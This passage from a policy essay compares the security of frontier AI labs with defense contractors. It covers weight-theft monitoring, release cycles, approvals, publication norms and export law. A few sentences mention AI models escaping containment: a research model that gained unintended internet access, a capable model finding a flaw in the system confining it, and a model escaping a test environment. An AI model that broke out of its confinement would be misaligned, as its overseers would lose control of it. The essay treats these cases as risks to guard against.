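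So checking the traffic answers much of the objection to caps, even for a mass service, since a model stolen over a year may be out of date by the end. It protects small secrets much less well. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, that a valuable training method can be just a few lines of code. At 0.03 bits per token, even the smaller site would leak 38 megabytes a day, far more than a thief would need to steal such a method.

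It is also unclear how well the method would work in a large commercial service. The guarantee on false alarms holds only while the customers' requests, the model and the serving software stay similar to those the company used to set up the monitor. AI companies often change their models and software, and may have to recalibrate the monitor each time. The checks also cover only the answers the model sends out, so they would miss a thief who attacks the hardware directly, as in TEE.fail, or carries a server out of the building.

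## Release cycles shorter than a security approval

A security approval that covers only one version of a model also goes out of date quickly, because Anthropic and OpenAI have recently replaced their best models about every eight weeks.

### Two clocks

The table lists the two companies' main releases over the past twelve months. "Limited" means that only selected organizations got the model at first.

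| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | GPT-5.2 (11th) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (5th) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5th) |
| March | | GPT-5.4 (5th) |
| April | Mythos Preview (7th, limited), Opus 4.7 (16th) | GPT-5.5 (23rd) |
| May | Opus 4.8 (28th) | |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9th) | GPT-5.6 (26th, limited) |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1st) | GPT-6 Astra (3rd) |
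| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9th) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17th) |

Without the Mythos preview, the average gap was 55 days at Anthropic and 57 at OpenAI. Both companies also released cheaper models in between, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026). Google seems to release major versions less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was on sale by April, and Gemini 4 by the autumn.

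Weapons take far longer to develop than AI models. The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 43 of the Pentagon's major programs took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, to reach initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have a minimum usable version. Another 17 programs that have not reached that stage are expected to take 149 months. Even the Pentagon's rapid route for prototyping and fielding allows five years. In 11 years at their present pace, Anthropic and OpenAI would each replace their best model about 70 times.

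This contrast has little to do with security. GAO attributes the delays to causes such as immature technology, faulty software and poor test results. Security approvals take less time than building a weapon but much longer than eight weeks. The times below are rough, and complicated cases take longer.

| Approval | Typical time | What it covers | Does a new model restart it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Several months to a year | A company | No |
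| Top Secret clearance | About eight months in 2025 | A person | No |
| Accredited secure room | One to two years, with construction | A room | No |
| Authorization to operate | Six months to a year or more | A computer system | Possibly |

The last column matters more than the times. A cleared engineer stays cleared when her company releases Fable 5.2, and a guard outside a server room doesn't need to know which version of Claude is running inside. Slow clearances are a problem for a company that hires quickly or opens new sites, whether or not it releases new models.

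### Practices that need a stable product

An authorization to operate is a government official's written acceptance of the risk of running a computer system, based on an assessment of its security controls. It traditionally lasts up to three years, and a significant change to the system can require a new assessment.

Suppose an agency authorized a system running GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI wanted to replace the model with GPT-6.2 in November. The server would handle the new weights like any other large file. The network, administrators, encryption and logs would stay the same, so there would be little reason to check them again.

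But a more capable model can make old controls inadequate. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026). A model that is good enough at finding software flaws might find one in the system meant to contain it. The agency should therefore test the new model's abilities and the controls that confine it, but it doesn't need to repeat the rest of the assessment.

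Frequent releases make it harder to keep a fixed configuration. In June 2026, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 directed national security agencies to ensure that no company could materially modify an AI system they use without federal knowledge and approval. The same memorandum pushes agencies to get the most advanced models to their users quickly, as the law firm Ward & Berry notes in *Harden It or Ship It?* With a new model every eight weeks, an agency can do both only if it approves changes within days or weeks. Otherwise it has to keep using an older version.

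It can even be unclear which version a tester examined. Keverenge reports that after some early reviews of GPT-6.2 were unfavorable, OpenAI said it believed some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements to the model. An approval therefore needs to identify the exact file the tester examined, for example by its digital fingerprint.

The Pentagon's own programs show the risk of fixing too much too early. GAO found that most weapons programs still measure progress against cost, schedule and performance baselines set before design begins, and so risk delivering systems that are already obsolete. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling a new control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion. A security rule that froze an AI model's design would have a similar effect, though the baselines themselves are not security rules.

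Classification guides also depend on some stability. Contractors use a guide to check which facts about a program are secret, at what level and for how long. A submarine's guide might list the sonar's range as secret and the hull's length as public, and both decisions could stand for decades. Officials must review their guides at least every five years. A guide that listed an AI company's secret training methods one by one could be out of date within months, as researchers invented new methods and rivals discovered the old ones. It would last much longer if it instead covered the weights of every unreleased model.

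### Approving the process instead of the version

The government already has ways to approve software that changes constantly. In 2022, the Pentagon set out the conditions for **continuous authorization**. The team that runs a system must monitor its security controls continuously, be able to detect and respond to attacks as they happen, and build its software through an approved process that includes security checks. An official then authorizes that way of working, so the team can release new versions without asking for approval again. The team can lose the authorization if its monitoring or defenses get worse.

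An AI company could meet similar conditions for its inference servers. For each new model, the company would record the fingerprint of the weights, run a standard set of attacks against the servers, confirm the limits on outgoing data, and recalibrate its monitors. Government reviewers would see the results as they came in. Automated checks are good at finding a server with the wrong settings but much worse at finding an engineer who works for a foreign intelligence service, so they can't replace vetting or surprise inspections.

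FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has moved in the same direction. Its traditional process relied on long written descriptions of security controls and often took more than a year. **FedRAMP 20x**, which began in 2025, asks instead for evidence that computers can collect and check automatically, and it has prioritized AI services. FedRAMP also now lets providers make many changes and notify agencies afterward. For example, a provider can add a model to an approved AI service this way, as long as the change doesn't expose federal data to a new service.

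FedRAMP mainly protects the government's data inside a service, though, and a service could protect that data well while leaving its model weights exposed to the company's own staff. Mitch and colleagues sketch an extension that would authorize the AI developer itself. The developer would submit a security plan, pass an outside assessment, and then report incidents, scan for vulnerabilities and renew the authorization periodically. Because the authorization would cover the developer, the developer would not have to restart the process for each new model.

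### Thirty days before release

The White House created a different kind of check in an executive order of June 2, 2026. The order directs agencies to develop classified tests for deciding which AI systems are "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access up to 30 days before the planned release. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the government gets access before the "select trusted partners" in the private sector who receive the model early.

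The arrangement is voluntary, and the order says it does not create a licensing system. But the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models ten days later, so companies may doubt how voluntary it is. They also had trouble finding out what the arrangement covers. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model and that the administration had not made the framework public by mid-October.

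A 30-day review delays each release, but it doesn't have to make releases less frequent, because the company can work on the next model while the government tests this one. If a review takes *D* days and a new model is ready every *I* days, the average number of models under review at once is

*D* / *I*.

With a new model every 56 days, a 30-day review of each one means the government is testing a model about half the time. If each model needed eight months for approval, as a person's Top Secret clearance does, about four models would be waiting at any moment, and customers would always be about four versions behind.

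The review checks models for dangerous abilities, especially in hacking, before public release. It does little to prevent theft and could make theft slightly easier, since more people can access a model while it is still secret. The order calls for protections against hackers and insiders during the review, but the details of those protections were also unpublished.

### How quickly a stolen model loses value

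The argument that fast progress makes strict security unnecessary relies on a stolen model soon being out of date. How soon depends on how quickly the best models improve, not on how often companies release them. OpenAI's gap between main releases grew from 28 days in early spring to 75 in the autumn, and nothing suggests that its research slowed to match.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a model that is *t* months old trails the newest by a factor of

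2^(*t* / 3.6).

After one month the factor is 1.2, after eight months it is 4.7, and after a year it is about 10.

An actual year-old model does somewhat better than this. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about five hours. The best public models a year later reached up to 27 hours in METR's tests, only about five times as long. But METR had switched to newer, harder tasks by then, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

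The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would put the yearly growth factor between about 8 and 13. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain.

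The practical meaning of a factor of ten is less clear. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees internally, and that OpenAI's grew more slowly from June to October. If he is right, a stolen model stays useful for longer than the formula suggests.

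The formula compares the stolen model with newer ones, but the stolen model doesn't get any worse. If it could do five hours of a programmer's work when the thief took it, it still can. A state that wants to match the best American AI will soon need something newer, but the stolen model may be enough for a state that wants to break into a hospital running old software. The security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that by September, less than 1 percent of the flaws that Anthropic's partners had found with Mythos had been fixed.

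A thief will also compare the stolen model with what he could get without stealing. Suppose a state's best model is six months behind the American frontier, and both sides improve at METR's rate. On the day of the theft, the stolen model's horizon is about three times as long as that of the state's own model. The state would have built an equally good model six months later anyway, so it would have to steal again to keep its six-month head start.

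This makes slowing a thief down more valuable for an AI model than for a submarine design, which might be useful to an enemy for decades. In the previous section's example, checking the traffic stretched the theft of a 1-terabyte model from one day to more than 200, by which time the six-month head start would be gone.

### Research and methods

But the head start could grow if the thief used the stolen model to do AI research. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research probably caused most of the speedup, according to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

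If a stolen model doubled a state's rate of research for six months, the state would end up six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It would probably gain less than that, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power strongly limits such gains, but he expects it could still limit them later. A state with far fewer chips than Anthropic would presumably reach that limit sooner.

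How much a stolen model speeds up a thief's research also depends on the model's age. Anthropic was already using its own models before October 2025, but progress was slower then, so a thief shouldn't expect models from that period to double his research speed. That speedup comes mainly from the newest models, including unreleased ones.

Training methods can stay valuable for longer than any model. A method that cuts the cost of training by a third can do so for each new model until a better method replaces it. Anthropic seems to take seriously the risk that other developers will learn its methods. It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could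 accelerate other AI developers". Yet the company sells access to its models to almost anyone outside the countries it blocks.

Fast progress is therefore a reasonable argument for spending less on guarding old weights, but not for neglecting new weights or the methods behind them.

### Is the pace a choice?

AI companies can hold back a release when they want to. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations on April 7 but waited nine weeks, until June 9, to sell a model of that class to the public because it wanted better safeguards first. The wait was twice as long as the government's review period. Anthropic released two other models in the meantime, so its customers still got regular improvements.

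Companies have also paused or delayed training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic is also holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

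These decisions show that a company can stop for weeks and survive, but they are weaker evidence that it can slow its research much. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 less than seven weeks after its pause ended. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the training delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

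The companies also chose when to pause and for how long. But if they had to wait eight months before every release, customers could switch to a competitor that didn't. A law that bound every American developer would remove some of this competitive pressure, but not the pressure from Chinese developers. Strict security would also take money and research time, and some recruits would choose to work elsewhere.

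A 30-day review is well short of the delays that companies have already accepted. Longer approvals are practical if they cover people, buildings and ways of working, because a company can get these approved long before the next model is ready.

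## Publication, open weights and the movement of ideas

A training method can stay valuable for years, but there is little point in guarding it if the company's own researchers publish it. Modern AI developed in universities and in company labs that operated much like universities. According to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), Google and Microsoft led other companies in AI publications and citations over the previous 13 years. One objection to defense-style secrecy, based on this history, is that researchers who are used to publishing will never work as secretly as submarine engineers do.

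The objection conflates four things that people call openness. A company can publish its research, publish safety reports and the results of tests on its models, and release open weights, which anyone may download. Its staff can also take ideas to new employers, with or without the company's consent.

Papers, safety reports, open weights and departing employees each give away something different. A paper on a training method lets rivals copy the method. A safety report may reveal that a model can break into a corporate network, but not how to build such a model. Open weights give others a model's abilities, but usually not the data and methods used to produce them. An engineer who changes jobs can remember which experiments failed, though not a model's trillions of parameters.

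### How open the companies are

The table compares three frontier AI companies. The hiring figures come from the data firm Zeki, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Company | Research | Tests and safety reports | Open weights | Researchers and engineers hired for each one who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Selected papers, little on how it trains its main models | Reports with major models | Smaller models, such as gpt-oss | 5.7 (2025) |
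| Anthropic | Many papers on safety, little on training | Reports with major models | None | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Many papers, some after a delay | Reports with major models, sometimes late | Smaller models, called Gemma | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

Companies have published less of the field's most influential work since about 2022. They produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022 but only six of the 100 from 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. These counts seem to exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers.

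Total output, by contrast, has grown. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the number of AI preprints written entirely by company researchers rose every year from 2021 to 2025, to about three and a half times its starting level. But that figure covers every kind of company, and the whole field was growing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and found that the share with a company author had declined since peaking between 2018 and 2021.

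Since 2018, the papers that companies still publish have tended to describe their code, data and experiments more fully than academic papers do. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now choose to publish work that no longer gives them a competitive edge. If so, companies can publish more papers while revealing fewer secrets.

Frontier AI companies are more guarded about their main models. OpenAI left GPT-4's size and training methods out of its March 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since stopped disclosing the parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times of several of their largest models. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month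 embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

Safety reporting has held up better, although its quality varies. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing serious risks, according to Bengio and colleagues. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025) found that companies tend to disclose tests of their models' abilities and risks, but they give few details of their methods, and outsiders have little involvement. The average score on the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of that drop may come from new criteria and newly added companies.

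Releasing open weights doesn't make a company transparent in other ways. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, three of the most influential open-weight developers, as quite opaque. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without a technical report.

### What OpenAI gave away in November

OpenAI recently disclosed something it could easily have kept to itself. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a record of how well the company's base models predict text. A base model has been through the main stage of training, called pretraining, but not the later stages that turn it into a product. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

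−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_N) / *N*,

so a lower number means better prediction. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the models in the record, leaving out one internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, at about 0.156 a year. Outsiders could hardly have measured this, because OpenAI sells finished models rather than base models.

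Pachocki acknowledged that the numbers show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Raschka (2026) called the release "great and rare transparency" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic.

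Competitors learned that much faster progress was possible, but not how OpenAI achieved it. Knowing it was possible can still help them, because a research team will work harder on a problem once it knows someone else has solved it. Still, a company can evidently tell the public a lot about its progress without publishing its methods.

### Contractors need permission to publish

A defense contractor often can't decide alone what to publish. The Pentagon puts clause 252.204-7000 of its acquisition rules (DFARS) into contracts that involve sensitive unclassified information. The clause bars the contractor from releasing any unclassified information about the contract, or any related program, without written approval from the government's contracting officer. It exempts information that is already public and projects that the officer has designated in writing as fundamental research.

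Suppose an engineer at the sonar firm from the opening example wants to give a conference talk about filtering out engine noise. Her firm must submit a request at least ten business days in advance, explaining what she will present, where and why. As a subcontractor, it sends the request through the submarine builder. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself to publish its pretraining record.

Cleared employees also sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. Those with access to intelligence material must submit relevant writing for review before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without this review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

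AI companies instead use confidentiality agreements and trade secret law, which can be powerful. In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, in a case that Aschenbrenner and Arnold both cite. But trade secret law doesn't stop a rival from working out the same method independently, and the company can give up its own secret whenever it likes.

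### How far the law protects open research

The US government has long tried to avoid imposing defense secrecy on basic science. President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, issued in 1985 and still in force, says that the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify the work if national security requires control. It defines fundamental research as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research. The policy therefore doesn't cover a secret training method that a company develops with its own money, because the method is proprietary and the research isn't federally funded.

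The Commerce Department's export rules generally don't apply to unclassified technology or software that its owner has made available to the public without restrictions on further sharing. They also exclude technology that arises from fundamental research, including research at companies, if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions on doing so. The State Department's arms export rules are narrower and limit their fundamental research exclusion to accredited American universities.

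A company can usually take a method outside the Commerce Department's rules by publishing it. Publishing a model's weights seems to have the same effect. The department could order Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Fable 5 because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself. If Anthropic had already put them online for everyone, the department would have had no obvious power under those rules to restrict access, and an order would have come too late anyway.

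The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop a publication in advance. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government asked a federal court to block a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. The judge blocked the article under the Atomic Energy Act. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the order was constitutional.

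In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a mathematics student challenged the government's requirement that he get an export license before publishing the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, partly because programmers use source code to communicate ideas and officials had too much discretion to refuse licenses. The court withdrew this opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

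Neither case left a binding answer. A paper about a training method would probably get strong protection, since it explains ideas to other researchers. Weights are a harder case because no one can read an idea in a list of trillions of numbers, so a court might treat them more like a machine than like speech. The government's best argument would be that releasing them poses a specific and immediate danger, as in *Progressive*, but a model with many harmless uses is a less obvious threat than a bomb design.

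These protections limit what the government can force a company to keep secret. They give employees no general right to publish their employer's methods, and they don't stop a company from adopting much stricter secrecy on its own.

### Can people who like to publish keep secrets?

The retreat from publication is good evidence that frontier AI companies can restrict the spread of their ideas, at least for a while. Google DeepMind restricted its papers despite its strong academic culture. Researchers who had joined to do open-ended science resented the change. Zeki's researchers think the new rules may have made DeepMind less attractive, although Nolan's interviews with staff also point to rivals' pay, low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race.

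Nuclear physicists went through a similar change. *Situational Awareness* recounts how Leo Szilard campaigned for secrecy about fission in 1939 and 1940, against the instincts of most of his colleagues. In 1940 Enrico Fermi withheld measurements suggesting that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that graphite would not work, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them, but the episode shows that withholding one result can matter even when the general idea is public.

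A bigger difficulty is that researchers leave for competitors. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki. In June, Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI and Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic within a day of each other. California, where many of these people work, generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

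Rapid hiring adds to the problem. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff grows by about 152% a year. If that rate held over the past year, at least three fifths of those staff had been there for less than a year. Many probably arrived knowing another company's methods.

A cleared defense engineer who moves from Lockheed to Northrop remembers as much as an AI researcher who changes employers. She loses access to Lockheed's files but must still keep the government's secrets, and her new employer is usually another American firm under the same rules. A researcher who takes a secret from DeepMind to Anthropic also keeps it inside the industry, which hurts Google but doesn't obviously hurt the United States. The danger to the country is that a foreign spy can now get the secret by getting into whichever company is less well protected.

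### Rediscovery and open weights

Even perfect secrecy wouldn't stop rivals from finding a method themselves. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had taught the model to work through problems at length, but it withheld most of the details. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its training method. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had distilled its models (trained on their outputs), so DeepSeek may not have found the method entirely on its own. But other laboratories built similar systems after DeepSeek's publication, which suggests that the method was not very hard to reproduce.

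In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the end of publication would open large gaps between companies and between countries, unless the methods leaked. He thought leaks were probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have stayed closer than that. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on the simulated company network that government testers used in July 2026, while the leading American models completed 28.5. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported that the best public models could complete just over half of a simulated attack on a company. If the two simulations were about equally hard, K3 was roughly where the best closed models had been early in the year, perhaps five months behind.

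The gap was wider on the test of browser break-ins, but it seems to be closing. K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. The test has only 41 tasks, so the improvement is uncertain.

This shows that whatever secrecy American companies practiced did not give them a lead of several years. Aschenbrenner could still be right, because he made an exception for leaks. Distillation, theft, published research and independent discovery could all have helped Moonshot, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

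American companies also release open weights. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was not its best model. OpenAI reported that it nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's smaller closed models, on core reasoning benchmarks. Open weights cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them, so a company has to be sure that it will never want to guard them.

### Letting outsiders look

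If an AI company conceals its methods and test results, outsiders can't check whether its models are safe. This problem can be easy to miss when comparing AI companies with defense contractors. Defense programs partly solve it by letting cleared government staff see secret material. GAO's auditors, for example, can examine a weapons program in detail and publish their findings with the secrets removed.

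AI companies have begun to let evaluators work inside them, but have no agreed system for handling what the evaluators learn. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised these evaluators independence in September 2026, but until at least October 5 both wanted strict control over what the evaluators could publish, according to two people cited by Reuters (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would ban evaluators from working at two companies at once.

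Anthropic replied that evaluators it has already worked with choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it usually removes only secret details and lets evaluators disclose that it has made large cuts.

Evaluators could adopt a reasonable compromise from defense practice and accept lasting secrecy about training methods in return for a firm right to publish their main conclusions. A company would then have little reason to object to publishing a finding that its model can escape a test environment, unless the report explained how to repeat the escape.

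### What to guard, and for how long

Security can delay a rival only until it discovers the method itself. Suppose a rival would discover a given method independently at a rate of *r* per year, and would learn it through leaks at a rate of *l* per year. If the rates are constant and independent, the average time until it has the method is

1 / (*r* + *l*) years.

With invented rates of 0.5 each, the method lasts a year. Halving leaks extends this to 16 months, and stopping them completely extends it to two years, the most that security can achieve. The two years apply to one particular rival, though. If several rivals work separately, one of them will probably find the method sooner, so a company may lose its commercial lead while the method is still worth keeping from a foreign state.

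The periods below are rough judgments based on the present pace of AI progress.

| Secret | How long it is worth guarding |
|---|---|
| Weights of an unreleased frontier model | As long as no open-weight model matches it |
| Weights of a frontier model on sale | Six months to a year, until open-weight models catch up |
| Detailed training recipes, including failed experiments | One to two years |
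| The general idea behind a method | A few months at most |
| Ways around a model's safeguards | Until the company fixes them |

Training recipes deserve more protection than general ideas because they are harder to rediscover and fewer people need them. A company gains a little from a rumor that a rival has improved its training data, but the rival's exact filters and record of what failed could save it months of experiments. Weights need protection for longer if the model has a dangerous skill that open-weight models still lack, such as breaking into web browsers.

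Government officials who classify a document normally set a date for declassifying it, and the default is ten years if they can't identify an earlier one. That would be too long for most AI methods, for which a company could set a date months away and let its researchers publish afterward.

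## Companies that already sell protected technology to the world

Other companies have sold technology around the world while governments guarded the secrets behind it. GE sold airlines an engine built around the core of a bomber engine. Urenco enriches uranium for power companies in 20 countries. SpaceX sells internet access to households and a more secure version to the Pentagon, and the big cloud companies run both public data centers and isolated ones for intelligence agencies. If these companies kept their secrets without losing their customers, a mass market may be less of an obstacle to protecting AI companies' secrets than it seems. But the US government also tried to control encryption software, another mass-market product, in the 1990s and largely gave up.

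### A bomber's engine on an airliner

In 1972, GE and the French state-owned engine maker Snecma proposed to develop an airliner engine together, the CFM56. GE would supply the core, which compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to keep the compressor turning. CFM International's *Success Built On Commitment* traces this core to the F101 engine, which GE had developed for the Air Force's B-1 bomber. The U.S. government had spent about $100 million on the parts that the CFM56 would use.

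The White House refused an export license. Treasury Secretary George Shultz objected that France would get critical technology at American expense years before the B-1 entered service, according to GE Aerospace's *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*. GE then offered a compromise, which the presidential aide Flanigan explained to President Nixon in the 1973 *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for International Economic Affairs*. GE would send the engine core to France in late 1974 instead of 1973, take charge of fitting the engine together, and do the most sensitive tests in the United States. It would also pay the government $20,000 for each engine sold.

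The Pentagon still thought the physical safeguards were inadequate and would have preferred to refuse the license. Nixon approved it on condition that France sign an agreement to protect the technology. GE then built the cores in the United States and shipped them to Snecma, which added its own parts. Despite these restrictions, the two companies have delivered more than 30,000 engines, compared with the sales of about 4,000 implied by GE's royalty forecast.

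The government wanted to keep Snecma from learning how to design and make the core, but airlines got the whole engine and could take it apart for maintenance. This was tolerable because someone who takes an engine apart can learn its shape far more easily than the methods of making it, such as how to cast blades that survive in gas hotter than their melting point. China bought CFM56 engines in the 1980s and reportedly drew on their core for a fighter engine, the WS-10, but took more than 20 years to get it into regular service.

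Flanigan noted that the compromise would release the core three years earlier than Pentagon practice usually allowed, so the two sides were partly bargaining over how long to keep it secret. By 2000, airlines and the military were openly flying the same family of engines. The US Air Force was by then the engine's largest customer, with about 1,800 on order or delivered for tankers and reconnaissance planes, according to CFM International's *USAF Expands KC-135R and RC-135 Fleets with New CFM56-2 Engine Orders* (2000).

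Model weights are far easier to copy than an engine, so the comparison with AI fails on that point. But a government worried about a new AI model could still follow Nixon's approach to the engine by accepting a delay, keeping the most sensitive testing at home, and allowing the sale.

### Uranium from a black box

Most nuclear reactors need uranium with more of the isotope U-235 than natural uranium contains. Urenco raises the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which could also make material for bombs. It lists four plants, in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, and more than 50 customers in 20 countries. A power company typically supplies uranium and gets enriched uranium back, but it never receives a centrifuge.

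Even Urenco's plant operators normally can't look inside the centrifuges they run. Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco owns jointly with a French competitor, designs and makes them. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes the plants as black boxes with a few gray areas. In the United States, for example, ETC has given some classified design information to a small number of people at the nuclear regulator and at Urenco's subsidiary.

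The *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (UK government, 2007), a treaty between Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and France, calls uranium enrichment "a service activity" and leaves Urenco and its French competitor free to sell it. But a committee of the four governments must agree unanimously before the Enrichment Technology Company's centrifuge technology can leave their territory. Staff need a clearance and a need-to-know for most classified information, and citizens of other countries can't have it unless the committee makes an exception. The treaty also counts secrets built into the equipment as classified information, so the rules cover a centrifuge as well as its drawings.

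Owning shares in ETC gives no right to see its secrets, whereas the US rules on foreign ownership treat a foreigner's financial interest and access as closely connected. ETC's arrangement resembles the FOCI remedy in which foreign owners keep the profits but give up their votes, though the governments also protect ETC's technology directly. Urenco can earn most of its money from abroad because its customers' payments don't give them any influence over the centrifuge designs.

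Investors may dislike such conditions. When Urenco's owners considered selling their shares in 2013, the Dutch government wanted the right to dismiss directors and strip shareholders of their votes. Hibbs and Rengifo report that other shareholders and interested buyers said these powers would deter buyers.

Keeping customers away from the centrifuges also did not prevent the best-known theft of their designs. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took designs that Pakistan, Libya and Iran later used in secret nuclear programs. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed years to build enough working centrifuges.

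Urenco is the closest match to a company that sells access to a hosted AI model, and its black boxes resemble the sealed servers that Amazon now puts in customers' buildings. But a buyer can learn almost nothing about how a centrifuge works from enriched uranium, while a model's answers can be used to train a competing model. Inspectors can also distinguish ordinary reactor fuel, which is below 5 percent U-235, from the roughly 90 percent that weapons usually need, but no instrument can measure how dangerous an answer about a software flaw is.

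### Starlink and Starshield

SpaceX's Starlink service has more than 11,000 satellites and roughly 13 million subscribers, according to Defense News' *What is Starshield, SpaceX’s military version of Starlink?* (2026). It served 164 countries and territories in March, as Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Ready to Go Public in Massive IPO* reports. US agencies provided a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026), far below their share at Lockheed. SpaceX also launches spy satellites and does other classified work, so the NISP can cover a company that sells to a mass market.

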